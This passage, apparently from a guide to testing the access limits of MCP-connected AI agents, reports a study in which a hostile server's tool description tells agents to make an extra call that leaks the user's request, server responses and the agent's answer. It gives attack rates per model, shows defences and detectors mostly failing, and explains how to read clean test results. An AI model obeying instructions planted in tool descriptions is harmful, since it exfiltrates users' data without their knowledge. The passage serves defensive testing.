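| The model read the text and made only its usual calls | the model ignored the instruction, so the limit wasn't tested |
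| The model wrote the extra call and the host or server refused it | the limit held |
| The extra call went through | the limit failed |

### A larger test with hostile tool descriptions

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, ran a much larger test of this kind with 555 tasks, five ordinary MCP servers and four models. They also connected a server of their own and used one of its tool descriptions to tell the agent to make an extra call after finishing the real task. That call was meant to hand over the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer. The table shows how often the agent made the call.

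| Server | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 62.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 84.9% |
| Mapbox (maps) | 77.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 86.6% |
| PayPal | 86.0% | 96.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| YFinance (market data) | 84.0% | 99.5% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Playwright (browser) | 78.7% | 100% | 0% | 93.5% |

GPT-5's attack rate was zero in two combinations because it couldn't write a valid tool call for those servers, not because it resisted. It completed none of their tasks, with or without the attack. A tester who looked only at the attack rate would have judged both combinations safe.

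Without those, 18 combinations of model and server remain. In 16 of them, the attack changed the share of completed tasks by less than seven percentage points, so users would usually have got the result they wanted. When the call took place, 77% to 96% of the four leaked items were correct. A tester who checked only the assistant's answers would therefore miss this attack, but one who checked the list of calls would see it.

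Hu and colleagues tested three defences with GPT-4o on the GitHub tasks, and none of them helped much.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 74.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which surrounds untrusted text with reminders | 59.6% | 70.6% |
| A model that checks tool descriptions | 55.4% | 69.3% |
| IPIGuard, which plans how tool calls depend on each other | 60.5% | 70.5% |

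When tested on tool descriptions alone, the detector DataSentinel flagged none of 100 hostile ones. A second detector flagged 91 of them, but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones. Hostile and harmless descriptions are hard to separate by wording because both contain instructions on when and how to use a tool.

These rates don't apply to a company with a good allowlist. The attack works only if somebody enables the hostile server and the host allows the extra call without separate authorisation. The study didn't test allowlists or approval of individual calls, and its four main models date from 2024 and 2025. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the study tested only one configuration of each, which isn't enough to estimate a rate.

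### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tester plants instructions in 100 independent trials and none leads to a forbidden call. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 100 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295,

or about 3%. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out rates above roughly 3%, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer, except when there are very few trials.

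| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Three per cent is high for an assistant that reads tickets from anyone. If each malicious ticket had a 3% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The calculation includes only trials that could have failed. If the planted text didn't reach the model in 40 of the 100 trials, 60 remain, and the highest plausible rate rises to 4.9%. The trials also have to vary as real attacks would. Sending the same ticket 100 times measures the risk from that ticket but gives little evidence about other wordings. Hu and colleagues used five wordings on each of 160 GitHub tasks, so each model's 800 runs are less varied than 800 differently worded attacks would be.

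Fixed test attacks also understate what an adaptive attacker can achieve. In the same study, two published attacks succeeded about 4% of the time against GPT-4o on GitHub, while the one tailored to the task reached 63%.

The write tests need far fewer repetitions if ordinary software decides whether to allow a write. A database rejects the same change every time if the role lacks write permission, so one attempt per tool is enough, provided the same call worked with a credential that allows it. But a filter that inspects each query may block one write and miss another, as in the AWS server, so testing it takes many varied attempts.

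The company should therefore base its confidence in the limits on the refusals in the write tests. The planted instructions can still help estimate how often the model would attempt calls that the limits block, and how often it would misuse a tool it is allowed to call.

### Repeating the tests

A result applies only to the setup the company tested. On the GitHub tasks, the same attack succeeded 63% of the time with one model and 100% with another. Switching to a new model can also remove an accidental protection, such as the old model's inability to write valid calls.

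| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model | marked records and planted instructions |
| MCP server or its credentials | all tests that involve that server |
| Tool description or parameters | the inventory, marked records and planted instructions |
| Host, or the protocol version it uses | everything |

MCP lets a host subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, but it only recommends that servers send them, so the company still needs to compare tool definitions itself. The tester should clear the host's cached list before comparing them, or the comparison may use the old definitions.

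The log of a repeated test should match the earlier log, with the same refusals and no new routes. If a call that the server used to refuse now succeeds, the host should withdraw the tool until someone finds out why. The company can plan some of this work because the Model Context Protocol project intends to release a revision every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027.
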